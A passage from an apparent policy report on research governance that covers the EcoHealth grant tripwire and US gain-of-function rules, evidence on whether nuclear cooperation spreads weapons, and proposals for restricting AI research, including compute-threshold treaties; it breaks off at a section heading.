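The *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIH, reproduces the limit's wording. If a hybrid's growth was "greater than 1 log over the parental backbone strain", EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with that hybrid and send NIH the data. One log is a factor of ten, so the limit was ten times the parent virus's growth. This was a tripwire, a result agreed in advance that obliges researchers to stop and report. NIH used it as the point at which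 to review a project's aims and safety measures, not as proof that a virus was dangerous.

The condition soon changed. NIH left it out of the 2017 award notice by mistake. NIH restored it in the 2018 notice with different wording, which required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately but no longer required it to stop. The comparison also changed, from the parent virus to "wild type strains". When NIH renewed the grant in 2019, it dropped the condition because it judged that the new work, on more distantly related viruses, fell outside the rules. Each change had an ordinary administrative explanation, much as officials had approved each step in the pyroprocessing study's drift.

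### What NIH learned, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | EcoHealth files its fourth annual report, which includes results from infected mice |
| September 2019 | The fifth report falls due, but EcoHealth has only a draft in NIH's online system |
| April 2020 | NIH ends the grant, after allegations that the Wuhan institute released the COVID-19 virus |
| July 2020 | NIH reinstates the grant and suspends it in the same letter |
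| July 2021 | NIH asks for the missing report |
| August 2021 | EcoHealth submits it, and NIH staff see signs of growth above the limit |
| November 2021 and January 2022 | NIH asks for the Wuhan laboratory notebooks, which it never receives |
| August 2022 | NIH ends the Wuhan institute's part in the grant |
| September 2023 | HHS bars the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years |
| May 2024 | HHS suspends EcoHealth |
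| January 2025 | HHS bars EcoHealth for five years |

*The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) covers the first half of this history. The auditors blamed EcoHealth for filing its fifth report nearly two years late, but they also found that NIH had ignored its own rule to chase a late report within 30 days. NIH had demanded "immediate notification" without saying how soon or in what form. The auditors concluded that NIH had missed chances to act on a risk it had identified.

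They did not judge the science. NIH told them it did not believe either disputed experiment was connected to the COVID-19 pandemic.

According to NIH, the fifth report described hybrids that reached viral levels more than ten times the parent's and killed substantially more of the infected animals. The condition covered only growth, so a hybrid that killed more mice while growing at the same rate would not have triggered it.

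### EcoHealth's reply

EcoHealth disputed almost every part of this account, arguing mainly that it had already told NIH. It said the experiment in the fifth report was the one it had described in the fourth, which it emailed to NIH on 25 April 2018 with a request to discuss it. The two sides spoke on 18 July, and EcoHealth said NIH raised no concern about the results until long after ending the grant.

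NIH's reviewers compared the two reports and thought they probably described different experiments, although NIH told the auditors that it could not determine whether they did. The notebooks might have settled the question. If EcoHealth was right that the reports described the same experiment, that experiment took place in the year when NIH had accidentally left the condition out of the award notice. HHS maintains that the condition applied from 2016 until the first grant period ended in 2019.

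EcoHealth also objected to the measurement. Virologists usually measure growth by counting infectious virus, but this experiment counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which also come from dead or incomplete particles. The hybrids were ahead only early in the experiment, and by the end there was no significant difference. The experiment used few mice, and nobody repeated it. These are reasonable objections, and a review prompted by the tripwire could have considered them in 2018, but they don't justify EcoHealth deciding for itself that no review was necessary.

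EcoHealth's argument about wording is weaker. It said the award notice never used the phrase "immediately notify" and gave no deadline. The notice gave no deadline, but the 2018 version, as HHS quotes it, told EcoHealth to notify two named officials "immediately". The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report does not meet that standard.

EcoHealth blamed the late fifth report on NIH's computer system, which it said had locked its staff out after the renewal. NIH's technical investigation found no lockout and recorded EcoHealth using the system on 72 days during the two-year delay. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, gave another reason in an October 2021 email that HHS quotes, writing that once NIH had renewed the grant, "we assumed we didn't need to" file.

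EcoHealth said NIH had asked for the notebooks 18 months after telling it to stop paying the Wuhan institute. By then, hostility between the two governments had cut off contact between the scientists. EcoHealth forwarded the request to Wuhan and heard nothing. Congressional investigators complained that it had merely passed on NIH's letter and never asked for the notebooks itself. A firmer request might not have worked, but EcoHealth could have collected the records earlier, when its staff were meeting the Wuhan scientists several times a year.

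### A penalty five years late

In May 2024 HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding and proposed debarment, which bars an organisation from federal grants and contracts for a fixed period (*Action Referral Memorandum*, 2024). EcoHealth tried to keep its eligibility. Its board dismissed Daszak in January 2025, and the organisation offered to accept an independent monitor and give up all research on recombinant viruses, whose genetic material scientists have deliberately combined. The HHS official who decided the case wrote that the changes "came too late" to be believable and imposed a five-year ban. HHS gave Daszak the same penalty, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak*.

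The committee's announcement also called a laboratory incident the most likely origin of COVID-19, a claim that remains disputed. HHS's reasons were narrower and concerned the missed notification, the late report, the missing records and statements it considered untrue. Democrats on the congressional panel that investigated EcoHealth concluded that EcoHealth had not caused the pandemic, but they were just as critical of its reporting, so the finding on its conduct does not depend on one party's view of the virus's origin.

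The ban came more than five years after the fifth report was due. In the meantime, NIH gave EcoHealth two more grants in 2020 and a third later, all for research on emerging viruses. The penalty was severe, but it came too late to affect how anyone handled the experiment.

### From a pause to a ban

The 2014 pause ended in December 2017, when HHS published a framework for reviewing research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are microbes that scientists have made more transmissible or virulent and that could cause a pandemic. NIH staff screened proposals and sent doubtful ones to a committee at the infectious disease institute, which could refer them to HHS for a full review. Only a few projects reached HHS in the framework's first five years.

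None of the three EcoHealth grants that the auditors examined went to the outside review committee, although the institute had told its staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when choosing proposals for it. In April 2020 staff noticed a possible problem in one EcoHealth application and asked for more information. A week later they decided that the committee did not need to see it and added a stop-and-notify condition to the grant instead. The auditors did not say whether this decision was wrong. But the condition replaced an outside review when NIH had still not received the report due under EcoHealth's earlier stop-and-notify condition.

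In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that combined the pandemic framework with older rules on dual-use biology. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. NIH carried out the order through notices in May and June 2025, which its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists. The replacement took more than 14 months.

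The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if the work could also seriously harm society. Research that might produce such an outcome can still receive money, but only after a single independent, government-wide panel reviews it. The panel should normally finish within 90 days and must publish a yearly account of its recommendations.

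The older rules depended largely on a list of named pathogens. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy starts from the possible consequences of the research, whatever the microbe. Officials therefore don't have to predict which virus will cause trouble, but every biologist with a federal grant now has to consider whether the policy applies.

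The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". Purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, remains legal unless it involves one of those countries or another entity of concern. The restrictions apply once someone plans to make the agent. The ban also doesn't cover privately funded research, although universities that take federal money must report any such work they know of.

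The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies issue guidance and set up the review system. Under the policy, the guidance was due in mid-November 2026, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees.

### Designing a tripwire

| | 2016 condition | 2018 condition | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Growth more than ten times the parent virus's | Growth more than ten times that of "wild type strains" | Research that may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function work |
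| Duty | Stop work on that virus and send the data | Notify NIH | Stop the research and notify the agency |
| Deadline | None | "Immediately", undefined | 24 hours |
| Who first decides | The grantee | The grantee | The lead scientist |
| Stated penalty | None beyond general grant rules | None beyond general grant rules | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility |

The Wuhan scientists took the measurements, EcoHealth reported them, and NIH read the reports. Federal grant rules make the main grantee responsible for supervising its partners, so NIH had no direct relationship with the laboratory. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that money from the American foreign aid agency passed through two intermediaries, the University of California, Davis, and then EcoHealth, before reaching Wuhan.

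The auditors wrote that EcoHealth's contracts let it inspect its partners' records, but NIH found that the Wuhan contract lacked the access clause that federal rules require. A better clause would probably not have helped in 2021, because EcoHealth had no way to enforce it in China. NIH could have avoided the problem by requiring copies of the raw data while the experiments were under way. The 2026 policy bars funding for laboratories in countries of concern, but elsewhere the funder will still depend on what the grantee reports.

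The choice of baseline can decide whether a result breaks the limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hybrid of two natural viruses reaches a level of 50, its main parent reaches 4 and the other natural virus reaches 20. The hybrid's level is 12.5 times its main parent's, which breaks the 2016 limit, but only 2.5 times the other virus's. The 2018 phrase "wild type strains" leaves unclear which comparison counts. The day of measurement also matters, because EcoHealth's hybrids were ahead early in the experiment but not at the end. A usable limit would have specified the comparison virus, the unit, the day and the number of animals needed. The scientists could have settled these details in 2016, before anyone had a result to defend.

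The 2026 policy requires scientists to stop if their work may meet the definition, which applies to outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". The definition covers dangers that a growth limit would miss, including the higher death rate in EcoHealth's mice. But because it has no numerical trigger, two honest scientists could interpret it differently, and an investigator would find it harder to prove that either had broken the policy.

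The consequences of reporting also matter. Under the 2016 condition, a scientist who reported a fast-growing virus had to stop work on that virus but could continue the rest of the project. Under the 2026 policy, a report may end the project, since the government no longer pays for research that meets the definition. The penalty for not reporting is also higher, at up to five years without federal funding, and it can apply to a scientist who fails to recognise the problem. Whether these changes encourage reporting depends on how likely scientists think they are to be caught.

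The likelihood of detection looks modest. The review panel may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements in which scientists declare that a proposal raises no concern. Even at that limit, three in four false statements would go unaudited. Moreover, the audits are planned for proposals, whereas the EcoHealth dispute was about results. The government will still mostly rely on scientists to report unexpected results themselves.

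### Do such rules stop useful work, or hardly anything?

Many infectious disease specialists think the restrictions go too far. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports their concern that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. NIH accepted part of this argument under the 2017 framework, when it recognised that avoiding the research also carried a high risk. The paperwork also extends far beyond the dangerous projects. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), institutions must check all their life sciences research against the definitions.

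Supporters of the new policy think the earlier rules were too weak. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for a group that campaigns against such work, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the ban and the review of borderline cases because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. The record before 2025 gives this side considerable support. Few projects reached a full review, and EcoHealth's tripwire never stopped an experiment. NIH halted the grant in April 2020 over allegations about the Wuhan laboratory, more than a year before it saw the disputed report. Its stated reason was "convenience", which the auditors found was not a valid ground, and it had to withdraw the decision.

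The two complaints are mostly about different kinds of rule. A general pause stops work whether or not a particular project is dangerous, and the 2025 suspension was still in force when the new policy appeared. Case-by-case review let almost all projects proceed. Few projects may have been referred because officials were lenient, because most virology is far below the threshold, or because scientists avoided proposing anything likely to cause trouble. The benefits lost because of the rules are even harder to measure, since there is no record of any vaccines that would have existed without them.

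The review panel's annual reports could improve the evidence if they include how many proposals it approved, changed or rejected, but they would still leave out projects that scientists never submitted. So far, there is stronger evidence that the earlier reviews rarely stopped anything than that they made the country lose useful science. The 2026 ban is too new to judge.

### Guidance for private funders

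Foundations and charities also pay for this research, and an American ban on federal funding does not bind them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological risks, led the drafting of *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* for members of the International Bio Funders' Compact, a group of funders that have committed to safety. The guidance is voluntary, and its publication does not mean that every member has endorsed it.

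Funders begin with a quick screen. They look for known pandemic pathogens, changes that could make an agent capable of large-scale harm, and agents whose risk is unknown. Proposals with none of these features go through the ordinary checks. The others receive a detailed assessment and, if the funder still wants to proceed, a plan to reduce the risk. Research that could cause widespread harm should go ahead only if the funder and the scientists can meet four core requirements:

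1. The work will be safe, secure and responsible.
2. They have taken measures to minimise the remaining risk.
3. They can give adequate assurances of substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan to distribute them fairly around the world.
4. No safer research could achieve the same public health ends.

The fourth requirement is the most useful for research that is safer in one configuration than in another, because the funder must compare configurations before paying. The guidance suggests asking whether scientists could learn the same thing by weakening a microbe instead of strengthening it, or by comparing natural strains on a computer. It also suggests asking whether the same money would do as much for public health if spent on something else, such as developing a vaccine. NIH's tripwire limited the experiment's result without requiring either comparison.

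The third requirement is harder to defend. Basic research seldom produces benefits in the near term, so a funder would have to either reject most of it or apply the rule loosely and accept optimistic promises. The timing of the review is another weakness, because funders assess the risk only after they have shortlisted a proposal for its scientific value. This saves effort, but it means that the people judging the danger already like the project.

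The guidance also requires scientists, before they receive any money, to have a plan for pausing work and notifying the funder if they find something unexpected and serious. This requirement is broader than a growth limit and would have covered the deaths among EcoHealth's mice. But it sets no deadline or penalty, so each funder has to write those into its own contracts. The guidance does not yet cover projects in which AI helps to design organisms or genetic sequences that a laboratory could make. A separate framework for those is in preparation.

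## Does peaceful cooperation lead to weapons?

Grant conditions and treaty limits on research are both based on the assumption that help with peaceful work can contribute to weapons. A single case can show that this happens, but not how often. Since 2009, political scientists have tried to estimate how often by comparing many countries using several decades of data, but they disagree.

### India's 1974 test

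India was the case that shaped policy. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water that slowed its neutrons. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. Indian engineers built their own plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's fuel, using chemistry that the United States had declassified. In May 1974 they used that plutonium in an underground explosion, which the Indian government called peaceful.

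The supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to export nuclear equipment only under IAEA safeguards. By July 1976 a White House review of nuclear policy was focusing on the fuel cycle and plutonium, according to the Ford Library's *Notes for Meeting with the President* (1976). In 1978 the United States began requiring its customers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those with no American equipment. The suppliers' group adopted the same rule in 1992.

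Foreign help clearly made India's 1974 test easier. But India had lost a war to China in 1962 and watched China test a bomb two years later, so it might have built its own plutonium reactor if Canada had refused.

### Agreements, fuel plants and IAEA projects

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) uses data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that trained scientists and working reactors make a later weapons programme easier, so a threatened government is more tempted to begin one. His case studies were India and Pakistan. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk, and he concluded that "proliferation-proof"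 assistance does not exist.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, looked at a narrower category he called sensitive assistance. A country receives sensitive assistance if a more advanced state helps it design a weapon, gives it a significant amount of weapon-grade material, or helps it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. He found 12 recipients, from China in 1958 to Libya and North Korea in 1997.

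His data covered 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He used a statistical model to estimate each country's yearly risk of acquiring nuclear weapons, allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. Sensitive help raised the risk by 711 per cent, or about eightfold. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, the increase was 338 per cent.

Those figures are based on very few events. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help first. The standard error Kroenig reports implies a range from about twice the risk to 28 times. The result held when he removed any one of the three countries, but not when he removed two.

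Reactors do not count as sensitive help, so India was not among the 12 recipients. India's case led governments to tighten nuclear trade, but in these data it got the bomb without the most dangerous kind of assistance.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) extended the analysis to the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help. It found that countries receiving fuel-cycle aid from the programme were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. The result is awkward for the IAEA because the agency also runs the inspections.

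### A dispute over reactors

In 2010 Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's own results on ordinary civilian help already conflicted with Fuhrmann's. He had found a negative association between ever receiving foreign help to build a research or power reactor and acquiring the bomb, and the association was statistically significant in some versions of his model. He suggested that the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working.

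Fuhrmann's count of agreements captures training and exchanges that a yes-or-no question about reactors misses. It also covers the early stage, when a government decides whether to start a programme. But a country can sign an agreement and receive little help. More than 20 countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Five of them, Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, appear in another study's list of countries that pursued nuclear weapons. For these five, the agreements may be a better measure of ambition than of help received, although most of them did get smaller reactors or training.

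### Power reactors and weapons programmes

That list comes from *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), which counts power reactors instead of agreements and compares how often countries with and without reactors started a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000. A country-year is one country observed for one year, and the numbers of programmes below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

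| Situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |

Countries with nuclear energy programmes were about two and a half times as likely as other countries to start seeking nuclear weapons if unfinished reactors count as a programme, but slightly less likely if only working reactors count. The reversal depends on three countries whose reactors were still under construction.

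Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and better able to build bombs. After Miller allowed for wealth and industry, an energy programme was associated with 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but that estimate could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity alone multiplied the odds by about seven. None of the nine versions of his model gave a statistically clear effect, and in seven the association was negative. With so few events, such tests can miss a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledged, so his results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

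Energy programmes also made little difference to whether countries succeeded in acquiring nuclear weapons. Of the countries that sought them after 1953, four out of nine with an energy programme acquired them (44 per cent), compared with three out of eight without one (38 per cent). But if North Korea, which briefly had foreign-designed power reactors under construction, counts as having a programme, the rates become 50 and 29 per cent.

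Miller gives two political reasons why reactors might not lead to bombs, even though running them teaches skills useful for making weapons. One is that an energy programme attracts attention. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated 15 per cent of weapons programmes in countries with power reactors and 52 per cent in countries without them. But they overestimated nearly half of the programmes in countries with reactors, and the declassified assessments may not be typical of the rest.

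A country that depends on nuclear power also has more to lose from sanctions. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials discussing American demands said Taiwan had to accept them. Nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

India, France, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other interests mattered more. South Africa's leaders thought that sanctions over apartheid would continue whatever they did about the bomb. These exceptions suggest that having reactors restrains governments only if suppliers are willing to cut them off.

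Many of these controls exist because the Indian test alarmed the suppliers. Miller calls the old fear that reactors lead to weapons partly a "self-defeating prophecy". His findings therefore describe cooperation under inspection and the threat of sanctions, and they are weak evidence of what would happen if suppliers dropped the rules. Belarus, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have all begun building power reactors since 2009, and none is known to have started a weapons programme. This is consistent with Miller's view but adds little evidence for it.

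### Countries that want weapons may look for help

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because countries do not receive nuclear help at random. A government that already wants the bomb has more reason to ask for help, so help and weapons can be correlated even if the help does not contribute to the weapons.

Suppose 10 of 100 countries are determined to get the bomb. Each of the 10 has a 50 per cent chance of success, with or without help, and the other 90 never try. Eight of the determined countries and 12 of the others receive help. Four of the 20 recipients get the bomb (20 per cent), as does one of the 80 countries without help (1.25 per cent). Recipients look 16 times as likely to succeed, even though the help made no difference, because the determined countries were more likely to receive it.

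Suppliers' choices about whom to help can also distort the apparent effect of that help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that strategic interests explained civilian nuclear agreements much better than concern about proliferation did. Kroenig found that states were more likely to give sensitive help to countries with which they shared an enemy. Countries with dangerous enemies have more reason to want the bomb, so this would make help look more harmful than it is. But suppliers sometimes refuse a country because they suspect it of seeking weapons. In the 1970s, American pressure stopped or restricted sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Such refusals can make help look less harmful than it is, because some of the countries most likely to misuse it never receive all they ask for.

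Kroenig dealt with the problem in two ways. He looked only at countries that already had weapons programmes, which roughly halved the estimated effect but left it large. He also matched observations of countries that had received help with those of the most similar countries that had not, and found that the risk with help was almost 13 times the risk without it. But he could match only on measured factors, such as income and rivalries, and there is no reliable measure of how badly a leader wants a bomb.

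Sweden shows how hard it is to separate motive from effect. Its cooperation with the United States became an obstacle to building weapons, although it looks like a clear case of selection because Sweden had started its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons programme. Swedish reactors used American heavy water, and diverting their plutonium to bombs would have violated the spirit of the agreement with the United States. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States supplied the fuel on condition of American inspections, and kept the price low partly to encourage that choice. Sweden never built a bomb, though the cooperation was not the only reason.

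### When outside help gets in the way

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that countries receiving nuclear assistance would still struggle without tacit knowledge, which is central to Ding's later study of warhead locks. In a chapter titled "Stop Helping Me", Montgomery also argued that assistance can hold a nuclear programme back. Engineers who work with an imported plant may come to depend on foreign parts and advice and never learn to solve problems themselves.

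Hymans (2011) similarly argued, using Yugoslavia as his case, that civilian cooperation could "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build weapons. For example, foreign training can give the best scientists the contacts they need to leave. Yugoslavia considered nuclear weapons and later built a power reactor, but it never took major steps towards a bomb.

Most recipients of sensitive help did not get the bomb either. Nine of the 12 had no bomb by 2000, though North Korea tested its first device in 2006. Libya received enrichment equipment and a weapon design from Pakistan but later gave up its programme without producing a weapon.

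But the successful cases show how a supplier can overcome the shortage of tacit knowledge. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they had helped with was fully operational. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. In 1958 Israel had little more than a small research reactor, and by 1967 it had assembled its first weapon. Equipment and drawings may achieve little alone but can be far more useful when experienced people come with them. None of the statistical studies measured how long foreign experts stayed, so they cannot show how much their presence matters.

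### Large increases in small risks

A 711 per cent increase in risk can still leave the risk low if it was very low before the recipient got help. The table applies the studies' estimates to three recipients, assuming the estimates are real effects. The first starting rate is Miller's for countries without an energy programme, and the other two are invented.

| Help and recipient | Outcome | Yearly chance without help | Multiplied by | Yearly chance with help | Chance over ten years, without and with help |
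|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors for a typical country | Starts a weapons programme | 0.20% | 1.4 | 0.28% | 2.0% and 2.8% |
| Sensitive help for a typical country | Acquires nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 8.1 | 0.81% | 1.0% and 7.8% |
| Sensitive help for a country already seeking weapons | Acquires nuclear weapons | 2% | 4.4 | 8.8% | 18% and 60% |

The smaller of the two multipliers for sensitive help produces a far larger increase in the chance of success, because it applies to a country that was already fairly likely to succeed. Help adds about 42 percentage points to that country's chance over ten years, compared with about seven for the typical country. A supplier who knows only the percentage increase cannot tell these cases apart.

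A small risk for each country can still be worth reducing if there are many recipients. If 50 countries each faced the first row's extra risk of 0.08 percentage points a year, there would be about one additional weapons programme every 25 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on the benefits of nuclear power and on how many of those programmes would succeed.

### Which kinds of help the evidence covers

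The case against sharing enrichment, reprocessing and weapon designs is the best supported, with a clear mechanism and a large estimated effect, although the statistics rest on three countries. The evidence on general civilian help is mixed, and the better-measured effect of power reactors is small or absent. Joint American and South Korean research on pyroprocessing falls between these categories, because South Korean scientists learned a sensitive process but their country did not receive a plant. That research also began after Kroenig's data end.

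None of the four studies measures the effect of safety assistance separately from other cooperation. Countries might learn very little about weapons from an exchange on preventing reactor accidents and a good deal from one on warhead safety, but there are no estimates for either. Ding's four cases do not show whether sharing safety devices made anyone's arsenal more dangerous.

These findings also don't transfer directly to AI, even as rough multipliers. Political scientists can usually agree on whether a country has the bomb, and they have decades of records for most of the world. AI capability increases gradually, companies develop most of it, and there is no agreed event that counts as acquisition. Intermediate outcomes are hard to classify even in the nuclear studies. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons. A study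 that counts only finished weapons would treat those countries as successes, though Miller accepts that the ability to build a bomb quickly is not an ideal result.

Sensitive nuclear help is dangerous mainly because fissile material is hard to make. AI's nearest equivalent is a large supply of advanced chips, but someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training run. A training method can also reach many people in a few weeks, and no data set records who received it.

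The restraints on nuclear energy programmes would also be hard to reproduce for AI. Only 12 countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors in 2017, and a customer that lost its supplier could lose much of its electricity. The developer of a closed model has similar power over its customers, but loses that power if it publishes the weights or teaches a partner the method.

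## How far should AI safety research be restricted?

The nuclear studies can't be used to estimate how often sharing AI research would lead to harm, so people who disagree about restricting it base their arguments on how AI development works and on past attempts to restrict cryptography, physics and biology. Some would publish almost everything, while others would halt most research that makes general AI systems more capable.

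### Keep it open

Supporters of openness expect outsiders to find faults that a developer has missed or chosen not to disclose. Researchers who can download a model can check whether it behaves as the developer claims and attack it with the tools criminals would use. Some interpretability research is impossible without the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

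Secrecy can also slow defenders. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 specialists who wanted safety tools to be open. It notes that some commercial services give a verdict on harmful content but no probability, which prevents outsiders from calculating standard measures of accuracy. It also cites the American cybersecurity agency, which described a consensus that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who will often get the tools anyway.

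Supporters of openness most readily cite encryption as a precedent. The United States long classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Researchers published the key ideas in the 1970s, programmers put free encryption software on the internet in the 1990s, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws the usual lesson that export controls work poorly on software anyone can copy at almost no cost, and adds that experts who move abroad take their knowledge with them. The controls also made people less safe, because American companies had to sell foreign customers weaker protection.

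Critics answer that a developer cannot recall published weights or repair other people's copies. The comparison with security tools is also weaker for biology, because a company can often fix software within days, but nobody can protect a population from a new virus that quickly.

Tse and colleagues accept that release is irreversible. They reply that developers should set a lower danger limit for open models than for closed ones, since a closed model's owner can still monitor users and withdraw access. Developers can also publish tests, software and findings without the weights. This is a good answer for one careful developer, but it protects the public only if every developer near the frontier sets about the same limit.

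### Choose by area

A more cautious group would share only research with small side effects, such as the work on chip verification and written protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rated as low risk. Its best argument is that governments could start this work without a treaty, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail. A first step would be to bring Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety. According to the same paper, everyone has an incentive to spread solutions to the alignment problem, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about coded locks for nuclear weapons.

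The comparison also weakens this position, because training methods are more like the later locks, which Washington withheld, than the earlier ones. Limiting cooperation to low-risk areas would leave out the research that matters most for alignment.

Supporters can reply that companies already do that research themselves, whereas no company can verify a rival's promises on its own. This is a sound reply, but a policy about what to share doesn't limit what laboratories do internally, and most advances in dangerous capabilities come from that internal work.

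### Steer by capability

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes limiting particular abilities of AI systems instead of areas of research. Forethought considers the ability to do AI research the most worrying. Once AI can fully automate that work, each improvement could speed up the next, leaving governments little time to respond and turning a small lead into a decisive one.

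An international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a high compute threshold and also aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce another potentially catastrophic technology such as engineered pathogens. Companies could train anything else. The stricter version would require them to get permission for every run above the threshold, accept oversight, and promise not to improve the automation of AI research. The looser version would require no permission but would make it illegal to build a system above the threshold that meaningfully improved that automation.

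Forethought would also pay for abilities that help people cope with rapid change, such as forecasting, policy analysis, teaching, and finding agreements that both sides of a negotiation would accept. Governments could offer grants and prizes or promise in advance to buy such systems. Some of these abilities would be useful even if a rival had them, since a treaty that benefits both sides is easier to reach if both can see the benefit. Companies would have less reason to resist this approach than a general ban, because they could still do advanced research and profit from it.

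One reader of the note objected that it would be hard to define clearly which AI systems can meaningfully do AI research. This has become more pressing because Chen and colleagues' agents, running on a commercial model, have already devised and tested training methods by themselves. Forethought compares its rule to the law on financial fraud, which works even though no statute lists every kind of fraud. Only a few companies could afford runs above the threshold, so the project could audit them during training or place supervisors on their staff.

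Forethought admits that the rules might still miss a dangerous ability, or that someone might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. The second risk is much greater if the developer publishes the weights. The limits would also hinder safety research, because they would probably cover automated alignment researchers. Companies would lose a tool that some of them hope will solve the alignment problem, and only the international project could develop it further.

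### Restrict broadly

The most restrictive detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its technical body's decisions.

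The draft limits training runs by the number of operations they use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Developer submits code and data in advance, American and Chinese inspectors both approve in writing, and only listed techniques are allowed |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Banned |

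*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that other proposals for international agreements set their compute thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25. The draft's upper limit is about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and about a hundredth of that used in the largest runs of 2025.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research because a compute limit alone would weaken over time. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A training run of 10^24 operations could then match a model that takes 10^26 today, and a run too small to need approval could match one that the agreement bans today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design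 behind modern language models, saved about two years' worth of computing at once.

Article VIII covers four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability or greatly reduce the computing needed
- methods for training across scattered computers, or for evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

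A division of the technical body would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could do controlled research if their government monitored it and the division could review it. Governments would have to outlaw prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general AI abilities.

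A separate rule, the whitelist, would limit training runs above 10^22 operations to techniques that the technical body had approved. Inspectors would then not have to prove that an unfamiliar method was dangerous, and finding one would also be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

### What room the draft leaves for safety research

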